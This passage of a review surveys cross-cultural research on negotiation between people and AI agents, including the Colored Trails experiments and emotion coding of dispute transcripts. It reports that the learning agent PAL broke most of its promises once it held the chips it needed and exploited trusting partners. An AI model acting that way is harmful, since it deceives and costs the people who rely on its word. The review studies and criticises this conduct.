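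Researchers also need to measure income and experience with paid studies. Someone who has completed hundreds of studies may recognize a scripted quarrel and settle quickly. If one country's sample has more of these people, that country will seem more cooperative. Researchers can recruit equal numbers of newcomers and experienced participants in each country, and ask about income directly as well as varying the bonus as suggested earlier.

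The most convincing test of the honor account would probably be to vary the insult, with half the pairs in each country reading the harsh reviews and half reading polite ones with the same complaint. If the account is right, the harsh version should raise the failure rate more where honor scores are high, for example from 10% to 30%, than where they are low, for example from 10% to 15%. Income and platform experience would be similar in both halves of each country, so they couldn't cause the rise by themselves. They could still explain why it was larger in some countries, which is another reason to include several countries of each type.

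### Why nationality is a poor guide to one person

Suppose a study does all this and finds that the average honor score is 28 in one country and 24 in another, with a standard deviation of 7 in both. This would be a clear difference between the countries. But if an AI met one person from each and guessed that the person from the first country had the higher score, it would be wrong about a third of the time. It would then have to guess how each person's score affects their behavior in this dispute, which would add error.

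A pattern between countries can reverse among individuals within them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, students who saw more emphasis on honor around them cared slightly more about what others thought of them, but students in samples with higher average honor scores cared less. An AI that applied the pattern between samples to individuals would get the direction wrong.

People differ in whether they accept their culture's ideals. In Leung and Cohen's experiments, the type of person who was most honest and helpful in one culture was the least so in another. Two people from the same country may therefore react in opposite ways to the same offer.

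*Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents* (Ziebart, Dudik and colleagues, 2012) studied how a program could identify negotiators' cultures from transcripts and predict differences in their results. This approach at least uses a person's behavior rather than their nationality. But if a buyer's messages show that an insult upset them more than the lost money, the AI can address the insult without guessing where the buyer comes from.

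Country averages are more useful to the company running the AI. If talks fail twice as often in one country, the company should find out whether the translation, the refund policy or the AI's manner is the cause. It has no good reason to change its opening offer for every customer from that country.

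## Running one agent in several countries

Around 2010, researchers began testing the same negotiating program on people in several countries. These programs played a board game in which they traded colored chips with students in the United States, Lebanon and Israel. One agent beat people in all three countries, largely by breaking its promises. The programs are long obsolete, but few later experiments have let players break promises.

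### The Colored Trails game

Colored Trails is a computer game for studying how people and programs exchange resources. In these experiments, two players each started eight steps from a goal square on a board of 7 by 5 colored squares. To move onto a square, a player had to give up one chip of that color. Each player had 24 chips, but not always in the colors needed to reach the goal.

Each round had three phases. First, one player proposed an exchange, such as two gray chips for two yellow ones, and the other accepted or rejected it. A player who rejected a proposal could make a counteroffer. Next, each player chose which chips to send, without seeing what the other was sending. They could send everything they had promised, part of it or nothing. Finally, each could move one square. The game ended when someone reached the goal or failed to move for three rounds.

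Players got 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and lost 10 for each square they fell short. On one board, the players were "co-dependent", meaning each lacked three chips the other could spare. On the other board, an "independent" player could reach the goal alone, while a "dependent" player needed the other's chips.

The scoring rule shows what a promise was worth on the co-dependent board. Suppose the players can only make one deal, a swap that gives each of them the three chips they need. The ranges in the table depend on where the missing colors fall along the path.

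| What happens | Player A | Player B | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40–65 | 40–65 | 80–130 |
| Both keep the deal | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Only B keeps the deal | 195 | 25–50 | 220–245 |

By breaking the deal, A gains 15 points and costs B at least 130.

This game is an exchange of resources, not a dispute. Nobody has rejected a claim, and the players can't argue. Both can see the whole board and all the chips, so neither has to work out what the other needs. But players can break their promises, which can create a grievance during the game. The final score therefore also depends on what people do after they agree, which most negotiation experiments leave out.

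### PURB, an agent with hand-written rules

Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, built PURB (Personality Utility Rule Based), an agent for countries where nobody had data on how people would respond to it. PURB tracked each partner's helpfulness and reliability. Helpfulness was the share of the partner's proposals that offered more chips than they asked for. Reliability was the share of promised chips that the partner sent.

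PURB classed each trait as low, medium or high and followed rules the researchers had written by hand. It always kept its first agreement, because earlier research suggested that an early breach does lasting damage to cooperation. After that, it sent everything it had promised to a highly reliable partner and nothing to an unreliable one. With a partner of medium reliability, what it sent depended on which player still needed the other. For example, if a swap would let both players reach their goals, PURB sent half of its chips two-thirds of the time and all of them otherwise. It also gave more weight to the partner's score when the partner was cooperative.

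The 209 participants were students in the United States and Lebanon. Each played one game and received $20 or $15, regardless of their score. The researchers told them they were playing another person and revealed the truth afterwards.

PURB did not know where its partners came from, but it treated Americans and Lebanese very differently because they behaved differently. In one American and one Lebanese game, the person proposed the same trade, three green chips for two gray ones, and PURB accepted. It sent all of its chips in the Lebanese game and none in the American one.

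To measure promise-keeping across whole games, the researchers used points instead of counting chips:

*r<sub>j</sub>* = *u<sub>i</sub>*(*c<sub>i</sub>* + *t<sub>j</sub>*) / *u<sub>i</sub>*(*c<sub>i</sub>* + *o<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the set of chips player *i* holds, *o<sub>j</sub>* is what player *j* promised and *t<sub>j</sub>* is what *j* sent. The function *u<sub>i</sub>* gives the score *i* would get with a given set of chips. A reliability of 1 means *j* delivered everything promised.

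This measure counts an important promise more heavily than a trivial one. Suppose a player is three squares from the goal with a score of 65, and the partner promises the three missing chips, which would raise the score to 195. If the partner sends nothing, the partner's reliability is 65/195, or 0.33. Sending two of the three chips raises reliability only to 0.44, because the player still can't reach the goal. But a partner who promises two spare chips, together worth 10 points, and sends neither has a reliability of 65/75, or 0.87.

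Reliability averaged 0.92 among the Lebanese participants and 0.65 among the Americans, although the Americans made more generous first proposals. If both sides had kept to those proposals, PURB would have averaged 138 points in the United States and 99 in Lebanon. Gal and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have offered more because they didn't intend to deliver all of it. An experiment that ended at the agreement would have missed their lower reliability.

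The PURB agent outscored its human partners in the United States, 170 points to 146, but lost to them in Lebanon, 159 to 180. Gal and colleagues blame the loss on PURB's coarse categories for reliability. Lebanese participants' reliability was 0.96 when the two sides needed each other, but 0.87 when only the person needed PURB. PURB treated both as high, responded with a reliability of 0.96 to 0.99, and accepted deals that favored the other side.

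PURB did better in Lebanon than "lost" suggests. It earned only 11 points less there than in the United States, and the two players' combined score was higher, at 339 points compared with 316, out of a possible 360.

### PAL, an agent that learned when to keep its word

In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) replaced the hand-written rules with predictions learned from earlier games. Their agent, PAL ("Personality Adaptive Learning"), used neural networks to estimate how likely a person was to accept a proposal, which chips the person would then send and whether PAL would reach the goal.

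PAL fed these estimates into an influence diagram, which is a map of the decisions, uncertain events and payoffs in a problem. The diagram covered two rounds, with a rough estimate of PAL's final score at the end. PAL worked backward from that estimate. To decide how many chips to send, it calculated

*ES*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h*) × *V*(*t*, *h*)

where *t* is the set of chips PAL sends, *h* is a set the person might send, *P*(*h*) is its estimated probability, and *V* is the expected score from PAL's best proposal in the next round.

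Suppose PAL has promised three chips, worth 15 points, and still needs chips from its partner to reach the goal, which would add 130 points. If keeping the promise raises the chance of getting those chips from 50% to 70%, it is worth 0.2 × 130 = 26 points, so PAL should send the chips. Once PAL has all the chips it needs, keeping the promise still loses 15 points but gains much less.

PAL behaved roughly this way with 157 new participants, all students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. Haim and colleagues noticed that it became much less reliable once it could reach the goal alone. It was also less likely to honor agreements that would get the person to the goal, but more reliable in long games, where it had time to build up cooperation. Nobody had programmed these behaviors, which followed from maximizing PAL's own score.

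The table compares the two agents. "People" are the agent's own partners.

| Agent and country | Agent's score | People's score | Joint outcome | Agent's reliability | People's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURB, United States | 170 | 146 | 316 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| PURB, Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 339 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PAL, United States | 192.6 | 75.77 | 268.4 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| PAL, Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.86 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
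| PAL, Israel | 152.75 | 97.85 | 250.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

PAL outscored its partners in every country, by the widest margin in the United States. On the co-dependent board, it reached the goal in 92% of games in the United States, compared with 44% in Israel and 35% in Lebanon. Americans were quick to propose deals that would let PAL finish, and their reliability on those deals was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for PAL on deals that would let the Americans finish. About 93% of proposals in these games came after PAL had the chips it needed, so people spent most of the game bargaining with an agent that had little to gain from keeping agreements.

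In one Lebanese game, for example, the players agreed to swap two chips each, and PAL sent both chips it had promised. Under their next agreement, PAL would get the chips it needed to finish. The person sent them, but PAL sent nothing in return.

In the longer Israeli example, PAL kept the first two agreements and the person broke both, so PAL broke the next two. It then kept a small one-for-one deal. In the sixth agreement, the person promised the single chip that PAL needed in return for three. The person sent the chip, but PAL didn't send the three it owed. Haim and colleagues present this as an example of PAL's ability to establish a reciprocal relationship, but PAL stopped reciprocating as soon as the relationship was no longer useful to it.

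### Was PAL the better negotiator?

Haim and colleagues conclude that PAL improved on PURB because it outperformed people in Lebanon as well as in the United States. But in Lebanon PAL scored about 26 points less than PURB had, and it beat its human partners only because their average score was 85 points lower than that of PURB's partners. A company choosing between the two agents for Lebanon would have earned more with PURB, even though PURB scored lower than the people it negotiated with there.

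In the United States, PAL earned about 23 points more than PURB, while its partners earned 70 points less than PURB's. The two experiments had different participants, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the joint outcome was much lower with PAL in both countries.

Some people would have scored higher by refusing to trade with PAL. When PAL was independent and its American partner was dependent, PAL averaged 226 points and the partner 8.75. Under the scoring rule, a dependent player who never trades gets at least 40. The partners had given away chips and usually got too little back to reach the goal. In games with the same roles in Lebanon and Israel, people averaged 15.3 and 33.05 points, also less than 40.

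PAL's scores also have no human baseline. Haim and colleagues had records of 112 games between people in the United States and Israel, but they used these to train PAL and compared its scores only with its partners'. The study therefore shows that PAL could exploit people, but not that a person in its place would have earned less.

### Should an agent be fair?

PURB's designers disagreed about how cooperative a negotiating agent should be. Kraus recalls that Michele Gelfand, the cultural psychologist on the team, thought it needed to be cooperative because people break agreements they consider unfair. Kraus thought it should maximize its expected utility, and replied that if unfair agreements tend to fail, fairness should be part of the utility function.

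Kraus seems to be right in principle, at least about broken agreements. An agent that correctly predicts which deals people will break already has a reason to avoid unfair ones. But this works only if it can predict everything it will lose by being unfair. PAL looked two rounds ahead, and nothing after the end of the game could affect its score. People were also surprisingly forgiving during the game. Americans had an average reliability of 0.60 toward an agent whose own reliability was 0.19, so PAL had little reason to be fair.

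Gelfand's advice guards against such short-sightedness. If designers can't predict how customers will react next month, an agent that cooperates by default may do better than one that calculates precisely but ignores those reactions.

An agent can also value the other side's points for their own sake, and even a small weight on them would change PAL's behavior. In the simple swap, the agent loses 15 points by sending three chips, and its partner gains at least 130. An agent that counted each of the partner's points as worth 12% of its own would keep its promise to send them even if the partner could never retaliate. According to Kraus, who cited the discussions with Gelfand as a justification, a graduate student later built an agent that tries to maximize both its own expected utility and social welfare.

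### Why these results are hard to interpret

Each of PAL's partners played it only once and couldn't refuse to deal with it again, warn anyone else or take revenge in another game. A business that treated its customers this way would probably lose some of them, but PAL's score doesn't account for such losses. PAL's behavior is therefore a reason to be wary of the test as much as of the agent, since a good learning agent will probably break promises if the test rewards doing so.

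PAL's training data also differed by country. All three countries contributed games against PURB. The United States and Israel added the 112 games between people. In Lebanon, access to participants was very limited and each game took 70 to 80 minutes, so the researchers instead added 64 games against a version of PURB that they had made much less reliable.

In the training data, average reliability was 0.67 in Lebanon, 0.46 in Israel and 0.29 in the United States. Haim and colleagues connect the Lebanese figure to the importance of honor in the Middle East, but people had faced a different mix of partners in each country. Israel, also in the Middle East, had a figure closer to the American one.

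These averages could also be poor forecasts. Independent American players had a reliability of only 0.10 in the training data but 0.69 when they played PAL. Haim and colleagues attribute the high figure to reciprocity, since PAL was most reliable when it needed its partner. PAL adjusted to its American partners in these games, raising its reliability from 0.38 after the first agreement to an average of 0.48.

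Some evidence suggests that separate models for each country are useful. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues predicted how people would behave in the games against PURB. Models trained on one country's data did as well as or better than models trained on data from all three countries. This shows that the samples differed in ways that helped prediction, but culture is only one possible reason.

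Adaptive agents also make it harder to compare cultures. PURB had a reliability of 0.98 in Lebanon and 0.62 in the United States, so the two groups were in effect playing different opponents. Any later difference in their behavior could be a response to PURB's reliability. For this reason, Gal and colleagues had people make the first proposal in every game. Those proposals are the cleanest comparison in the study because PURB had not yet done anything.

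### The same script for Americans and Indians

In *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2015) used agents that followed a fixed script. They recruited 269 Americans and 146 Indians online to play five games of Colored Trails with the same agent. In the first four games, the agent made one offer that the person could accept or reject. In the fifth, the person made the offer.

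The first and third offers always favored the agent. Some agents returned the favor in the second and fourth games, and others kept making poor offers. Half of each kind also asked for favors explicitly and said they would owe the person one. Agents that said this but kept making poor offers were betraying their partners.

Indian participants trusted the agents more than Americans did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Mell and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on earlier research on people negotiating with people. Indian participants also accepted offers more often, including offers that left them worse off than rejecting would have. In the final game, the proposals Americans made created more joint value than those Indians made, by about half a standard deviation.

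The reactions to betrayal are the most useful result for anyone testing an agent. Among people who had accepted the first unfavorable offer, Americans became less likely to accept the third offer if the agent had broken its promise, while Indians showed no significant drop. But both groups gave their highest trust and fairness ratings to the agent that promised favors and returned them. A company that looked only at acceptance rates might have concluded that Indian customers didn't mind being betrayed.

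Some of the differences could come from how the researchers ran the study. They had collected the American data earlier. They set the basic pay 37.5% lower in India to reflect living costs, but describe the same lottery for everyone, with ten prizes of $10. Because $10 buys more in India, Indian participants might have been more reluctant to risk losing points by rejecting an offer.

### A human baseline in three countries

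A later experiment with a different version of the game included the human comparison that PAL lacked. Haim, Gal and colleagues (2017) recruited 500 students in Israel, the United States and China for *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting*. One player was a customer, and the other two were competing service providers who offered the customer chips. When the customer reached a provider's goal square, the customer and that provider each received 150 points. In this version, the computer carried out every agreement automatically, so nobody could break a promise.

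The researchers compared an agent with people in the role of customer, with human providers in both cases. The agent used an equilibrium strategy and typically asked one provider for 40 chips in return for 11 of its own. Without those 11 chips, it could not reach the other provider's goal, so the trade committed it to the first provider. At 5 points per chip, the provider's net loss of 29 chips offset all but 5 points of its 150-point bonus.

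| Country | Agent's score | People's score | People who reached a goal | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 403 | 294 | 83% | 315 |
| United States | 383 | 279 | 93% | 288 |
| China | 365 | 231 | 60% | 294 |

This is stronger evidence of skill than PAL's scores, and it is surprising because equilibrium strategies had usually done badly with people. Haim and colleagues think competition explains the result. A provider who refused the 5 points could lose the customer to the other provider and get no bonus.

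The agent's advantage over people was largest in China, at 134 points, compared with 110 in Israel and 105 in the United States, but much of the extra advantage in China came from people not reaching a goal rather than from how they bargained. Customers started with all the chips they needed to reach either goal, yet 40% of the Chinese customers didn't get there. Some players gave away chips they needed, and others kept bargaining until the game ended. Among people who reached a goal, the agent's advantage was smallest in China, at 71 points, compared with 88 in Israel and 95 in the United States. This comparison is imperfect because those who finished may have been better players. Everyone received the equivalent of $12 regardless of their score, so not finishing cost them no money.

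When the agent played a provider, the researchers adjusted its offers to each country. They used games between people to estimate how often customers reached a goal, and the agent made less generous offers in countries where customers did so less often. Its opening offer was 33 chips in the United States, 26 in Israel and 19 in China. As a provider, it scored 240 points to people's 200 in Israel and 255 to 220 in China, but in the United States it did not do significantly better than people.

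In Israel, the researchers then tried a version that estimated the smallest offer customers would accept. It opened with 21 chips instead of 26, people accepted its offers about as often, and its average score rose to 265. Data on which offers people accepted helped more than the national estimate had.

### When people know they face an AI

The PURB and PAL experiments hid from participants that they were negotiating with a machine, and the 2017 study told participants that they might face people or computers. Results could vary more between countries if participants knew they were negotiating with an AI, because people may also differ in how they think a machine should be treated.

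*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used two simple games to compare players in Japan and the United States. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

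About 600 people from each country played once, either with a person or with an openly declared AI. The "AI" cooperated at random, as often as human players in the same role had, and was not a language model. Because the rates matched, people could not be responding to an unusual style of play.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, second player in trust game | 66% | 56% |
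| United States, second player in trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |

The American participants were more willing than the Japanese to take advantage of the AI. They weren't simply protecting themselves, because most second players in both countries expected it to cooperate. Americans who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty, rating their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among Japanese participants who did the same.

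Karpus and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, which goes a little further than their evidence supports. The 10-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a substantial effect. The researchers have better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mainly from the trust game. They also compared new Japanese data from 2021 with American data from an earlier study, so the samples differed in timing as well as country.

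People in Japan do not always treat an AI like a person. The students in Osaka who bargained with GPT-5.4 offered it less than they offered each other. They were dividing a sum over several stages, while the second player in the trust game was deciding whether to repay someone's trust. A country's attitude to AI may therefore depend on the task, and either result would not necessarily hold in an argument over a refund.

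### Language models across countries

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model negotiates with people in several countries. KODIS comes closest in its range of countries, but participants were not randomly assigned to GPT-4, and its researchers have not reported the GPT-4 results. A related paper, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), studied what people consider acceptable when a model makes decisions for them in two economic games. It covered only Western, highly developed countries and calls for replication elsewhere before governments base policies on the findings.

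Using a language model also makes it harder to keep the agent the same across countries. PURB and PAL could make identical offers in Beirut and Boston because their offers consisted only of chips. A language model has to write in the participants' language. Fu and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which models' opening offers and the division of the gains changed with the language of the instructions. If a model did worse in Mexico than in Canada, that could be because it made different offers in Spanish.

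Researchers could test whether language affects the results by recruiting bilingual people within one country and randomly assigning the language of the negotiation. They should also report the model's offers and kept promises in each language, as Gal and colleagues did for PURB in each country. Without those records, readers could mistake a difference in the model's behavior for a difference between cultures.

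## Recording tactics and emotion

The terms of an agreement don't show how the two sides reached it. One seller may give a full refund after a quick apology and another after ten messages of insults, yet both agreements get the same score. To find out how an AI negotiates differently from a person, researchers also need data on the conversation itself. They can get this data by asking the participants what happened, labeling each message or tracking the offers.

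### What participants remember

After a KODIS dispute, participants rated ten statements about tactics on a five-point scale. Some were about their own behavior, such as "I expressed frustration", and others were about their partner's. Hale and colleagues therefore have two accounts of how each person behaved, which can show, for example, that a seller felt calm but seemed hostile to the buyer.

In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, 33% of disputes in the quarter with the highest frustration ratings ended in an impasse, compared with 6% in the quarter with the lowest. But participants gave these ratings after the dispute had ended, and those who had just walked away may have remembered more frustration than they had expressed. The ratings also don't show who became frustrated first.

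### Labelling messages

Coding means assigning each part of a conversation to a category, such as an offer or a threat. Researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. "I'll refund half, but you've lied from the start" contains both an offer and an accusation, so a single label for the whole message would miss one of them. Splitting messages into separate thoughts solves this, but Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* that the splitting takes people almost as long as the coding itself.

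Hüffmeier (2024), in *NegotiAct*, presents a coding scheme with 47 categories, developed with Elisabeth Jäckel and others from 89 earlier schemes. Human coders who applied it to 18 videotaped negotiations reached a kappa of .80. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 82% of messages and chance would produce 10%, kappa is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. But if they are looking only for apologies and each marks 10% of messages as containing one, guessing at that rate would also produce 82% agreement, mostly on messages without an apology, and kappa would be zero.

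*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, because its categories were unbalanced. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is lower when a category is rare. The two apology coders would score 0.78 on AC1, even though they agreed no more often than if they had guessed. A high AC1 for a rare tactic is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also report how often the coders agreed that the tactic was present.

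Three experts coded 128 messages from the board game, with an average agreement (AC1) of .678. Language models given instructions and examples agreed with the experts more closely than crowd workers did. The models did best on apologies and compliments and had more trouble with statements of personal opinion or feeling.

Human coding can take months and cost thousands of dollars, so a model that coded reliably would save a lot of work. Friedman and colleagues found that testing a model on tidy examples can greatly overstate its accuracy. They wrote 770 sentences to illustrate 19 categories, such as rejecting an offer or asking about priorities. Claude 2, a model from 2023, labelled 96% of the test sentences it was given correctly. On four real transcripts, it matched the human coders only 30% of the time, because real negotiators speak in fragments and rely on what has already been said.

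The researchers then switched to a 13-category scheme from Aslani and colleagues and gave Claude 3 Opus five complete transcripts that people had coded. It matched human coders 73% of the time on transcripts from the same exercise and 65% on transcripts from other exercises. These models are now old, but the drop from tidy examples to real conversations is a good reason to test newer ones on real transcripts too.

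Some of the mismatches were probably human errors. When new coders judged 100 mismatches from the first exercise without knowing which label came from the model, they preferred the model's label 68% of the time. Friedman and colleagues therefore estimate its accuracy at 73% + 0.68 × 27% = 91%. This assumes that the model was right whenever it agreed with the original coders, so 91% is probably too high.

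They also ran the model five times on each sentence and accepted a label only if it appeared at least three times. This filters out erratic labels but not consistent mistakes. In a small test, the model gave 24 of 27 statements the same label after Google had translated them into Chinese. The result is encouraging for translated text, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would code people negotiating in Chinese, who may express a refusal or a threat differently.

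Even accurate labels can make a talkative negotiator look more skilled. Li and colleagues found that players who wrote more also used more of every tactic the researchers counted, with correlations of at least .83. An AI that writes long messages could therefore score higher than a person on empathy, reasoning and information sharing. Researchers should compare how often each tactic appears per sentence as well as per message.

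### Tracking offers and concessions

Offers are easier to measure because they are already numbers. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations over the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers compared 100 negotiations in which each of four small OpenAI models played both sides to earlier negotiations between people, so no person negotiated with a model.

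They fitted each party's offers to an S-shaped curve:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the offer at turn *x*, *a* sets how quickly the party concedes, *b* is half the total distance it moves, *c* sets when it moves fastest and *d* is the middle of the curve. One of their measures, "burstiness", multiplies rescaled versions of *a* and *b* to show how sharply offers change at their fastest point. Another is the concession-rigidity index:

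*CRI* = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*)

*T* is the number of turns, and 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the period of rapid concessions. Human sellers had an index of 0.72 over an average of 5.6 turns, so they made their rapid concessions within about 0.28 × 5.6 = 1.6 turns. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini had an index of almost zero, meaning it conceded steadily throughout.

When people negotiated with each other, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. Some of the models playing sellers had revealed their lowest price early. Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but four small models are far too few to support this, and all four are well behind the best models of 2026.

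The curve itself is also questionable because it has four adjustable numbers, and a negotiation of five or six turns provides few offers to estimate them from. Shah and colleagues describe *d* as the opening offer, but in the formula it is the middle of the curve. If *d* were the opening offer, their figures would mean that human buyers opened at $230,500, more than they ended up paying. Researchers who want to know the opening offer should record it directly.

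To measure concessions in a dispute over several issues, researchers must first convert each offer into points. For example, a KODIS buyer with average priorities might start by demanding everything, worth 100 points. The buyer then agrees to remove their own review, which lowers the offer to 86 points, and later accepts a partial refund, which lowers it to 57.5. The first concession takes 14 points from the buyer and gives a seller with average priorities 30.3, while the second takes 28.5 and gives about 19.5. Only the first is an efficient trade, but concession size alone would not show this.

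### Anger in the jersey dispute

To measure emotion in KODIS, Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o read each message along with the conversation before it. The model divided a total of 1 among anger, joy, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and "neutral". In an example they gave the model, a threat to report the other party to the authorities scored 1 for anger. A message that mentioned the nephew and said the buyer didn't want to hurt the business scored 0.6 for compassion and 0.4 for fear.

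Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, whether or not the dispute was later resolved. In unresolved disputes, sellers responded with anger and buyers became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers generally didn't return the anger, and buyers calmed down. This difference appeared almost immediately after the first exchange. Sellers who reached an agreement also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers tended to return it.

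A calm seller may well prevent failure, but some buyers may have made demands that would both anger any seller and prevent an agreement. An AI seller could help test whether calmness matters by responding to the first complaint either calmly or angrily, chosen at random, while making the same offer. If calm replies led to more agreements, the buyers' demands couldn't explain the difference.

Hale and colleagues also tested whether emotions predicted how people felt about the dispute afterwards. They averaged each emotion over the conversation and used a linear regression:

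*F* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>(anger) + *b*<sub>2</sub>(compassion) + … + *e*

*F* is a rating of the outcome, process, self or relationship from a questionnaire on subjective value. The coefficients show how the rating changes with each emotion, and *e* is the part of the rating that the emotions don't explain. The proportion of variance explained, *R*², is 0 if the emotions don't help predict the ratings and 1 if they predict them perfectly.

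*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* reports that, in a sample of 406 disputes, emotions explained almost half the variance in buyers' feelings about the process and the partner. The average *R*² across the four ratings was .267 with GPT-4o, compared with .112 with T5, an older model that coded each message in isolation and labelled "Huh?" as joy. Most of the improvement came from replacing T5 with GPT-4o. Adding the earlier conversation and better emotion categories helped only a little.

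These are strong results for a method that leaves out what people were arguing about, but the regression doesn't separate the effect of emotion from that of the outcome. A buyer who got angry and received no refund may rate the process poorly because of the argument, the missing refund or both. Researchers could add the dispute's final terms to the regression and see how much of the variation in ratings emotion still explains.

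### When anger wins concessions

In deal-making, anger can signal that a negotiator has reached their limit and may leave, so the other side offers more to avoid losing the deal, though this doesn't work on everyone. In a dispute, anger is more likely to come across as an accusation, and people who feel wrongly accused tend to defend themselves.

Hale and colleagues cite experiments by Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux (2010) on students at an American university. In one, 155 students sold mobile phones to a buyer they believed was another student. The buyer was a program that made every student the same offers but sent half of them messages expressing anger at their proposals. European American students conceded more when the buyer expressed anger, while Asian and Asian American students conceded less.

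Another experiment, with 182 students, suggests that the difference came from norms about showing anger. When the researchers told students that expressing anger was acceptable in the study, Asian and Asian American students conceded as much to the angry buyer as European Americans did. When they said it was unacceptable, European Americans conceded as little as Asian and Asian American students did. This is better evidence than a comparison of two groups because the researchers changed the norm directly. But the participants were students at one university making a deal, so the result doesn't show how people in Asia would react to an angry shop owner.

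Expressing anger seems a poor default for an AI negotiator. It might win concessions from some people but lose them with others, and in a dispute it risks starting the kind of escalation recorded in KODIS.

### Biased coding or real cultural difference?

Hale and colleagues also tested whether a regression based on disputes between Americans could predict feelings in other countries. They fitted it to half of the American disputes and tested it on the other half and on the disputes from four other countries. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random halves and averaged the results over the four ratings.

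| Country | *R*², pairs within the country | *R*², mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | .236 | .227 |
| Canada | .211 | .214 |
| United Kingdom | .188 | .215 |
| Mexico | .137 | .170 |
| South Africa | .047 | .157 |

The American regression explained about a fifth as much variance for South African pairs as for American ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mislabeled South African messages, for example by labeling blunt language as anger. Another is that it labeled them correctly, but anger affected South Africans' feelings about a dispute differently than it affected Americans'.

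Predictions were better when South Africans argued with someone from another country, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. We would expect it under either one, since only one person in each pair was South African. There were also only 43 such pairs, and Hale and colleagues give no margins of error.

If a new regression fitted to the South African disputes predicted well, the emotion scores would clearly contain useful information. But if its coefficients differed from the American ones, the regression couldn't show whether emotion worked differently or GPT-4o consistently overestimated anger. To find out, researchers need people from South Africa to judge the same messages. Hale and colleagues recommend getting ratings from the cultures under study.

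In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) show why the choice of raters matters. They tested emotion-recognition models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. Only African American raters who spoke it judged those tweets. A popular model called SpanEmo labeled 60% of the tweets these raters judged not angry as angry. For tweets in General American English, the false-positive rate was 25%.

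Profanity influenced the models and the raters who were not African American more than it influenced the African American raters. If the other raters' answers had been treated as correct, some of the models' bias would have looked like accuracy. Only three raters were African American, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

The human check in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* has this weakness because all its raters were in the United States. The researchers found little sign that gender and culture interacted in ways that would suggest systematic errors, but this is only indirect evidence. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) points out that language models often reflect Western biases because much of their training text comes from English-speaking and Western sources.

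A better test would have South Africans and Americans each rate messages from both countries. If GPT-4o agreed with the American raters but not the South African ones about South African messages, its coding would be biased. If it agreed equally well with local raters in both countries and the American regression still failed, emotion would be more likely to work differently in the two countries. Until someone runs this test, an AI that seems to make South Africans angrier than Americans may only be causing more coding errors.

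### Testing an AI mediator

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps disputants reach an agreement without imposing one. Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI could mediate the jersey dispute, and they coded emotions and tactics to measure its effects. Of their 164 disputes between a GPT-4o buyer and a human seller, an AI mediated 55, a person mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

The human mediators were online workers without professional training. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message, and GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above 7. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's points. They were told to let the disputants settle the matter themselves if possible, but to step in if, for example, the argument became hostile, reached a deadlock or involved a misunderstanding.

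If someone had waited ten minutes without a match, the software filled any missing role with an AI. Sellers who were waiting for a human mediator may therefore have received an AI one, which could weaken the comparison. Hale and Gratch don't report how often this happened.

#### How well the emotion coding worked

GPT-4.1 coded the emotions. To check its coding, Hale and Gratch selected 50 seller messages that the model had not rated as completely neutral. They asked 255 online workers to divide 100 points among the emotions, with at least four people rating each message.

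| Label | Correlation between GPT-4.1 and the average human rating |
|---|---|
| Anger | .58 |
| Compassion | .44 |
| Neutral | .39 |
| Joy | .32 |
| Sadness | .10 |
| Fear | .03 |

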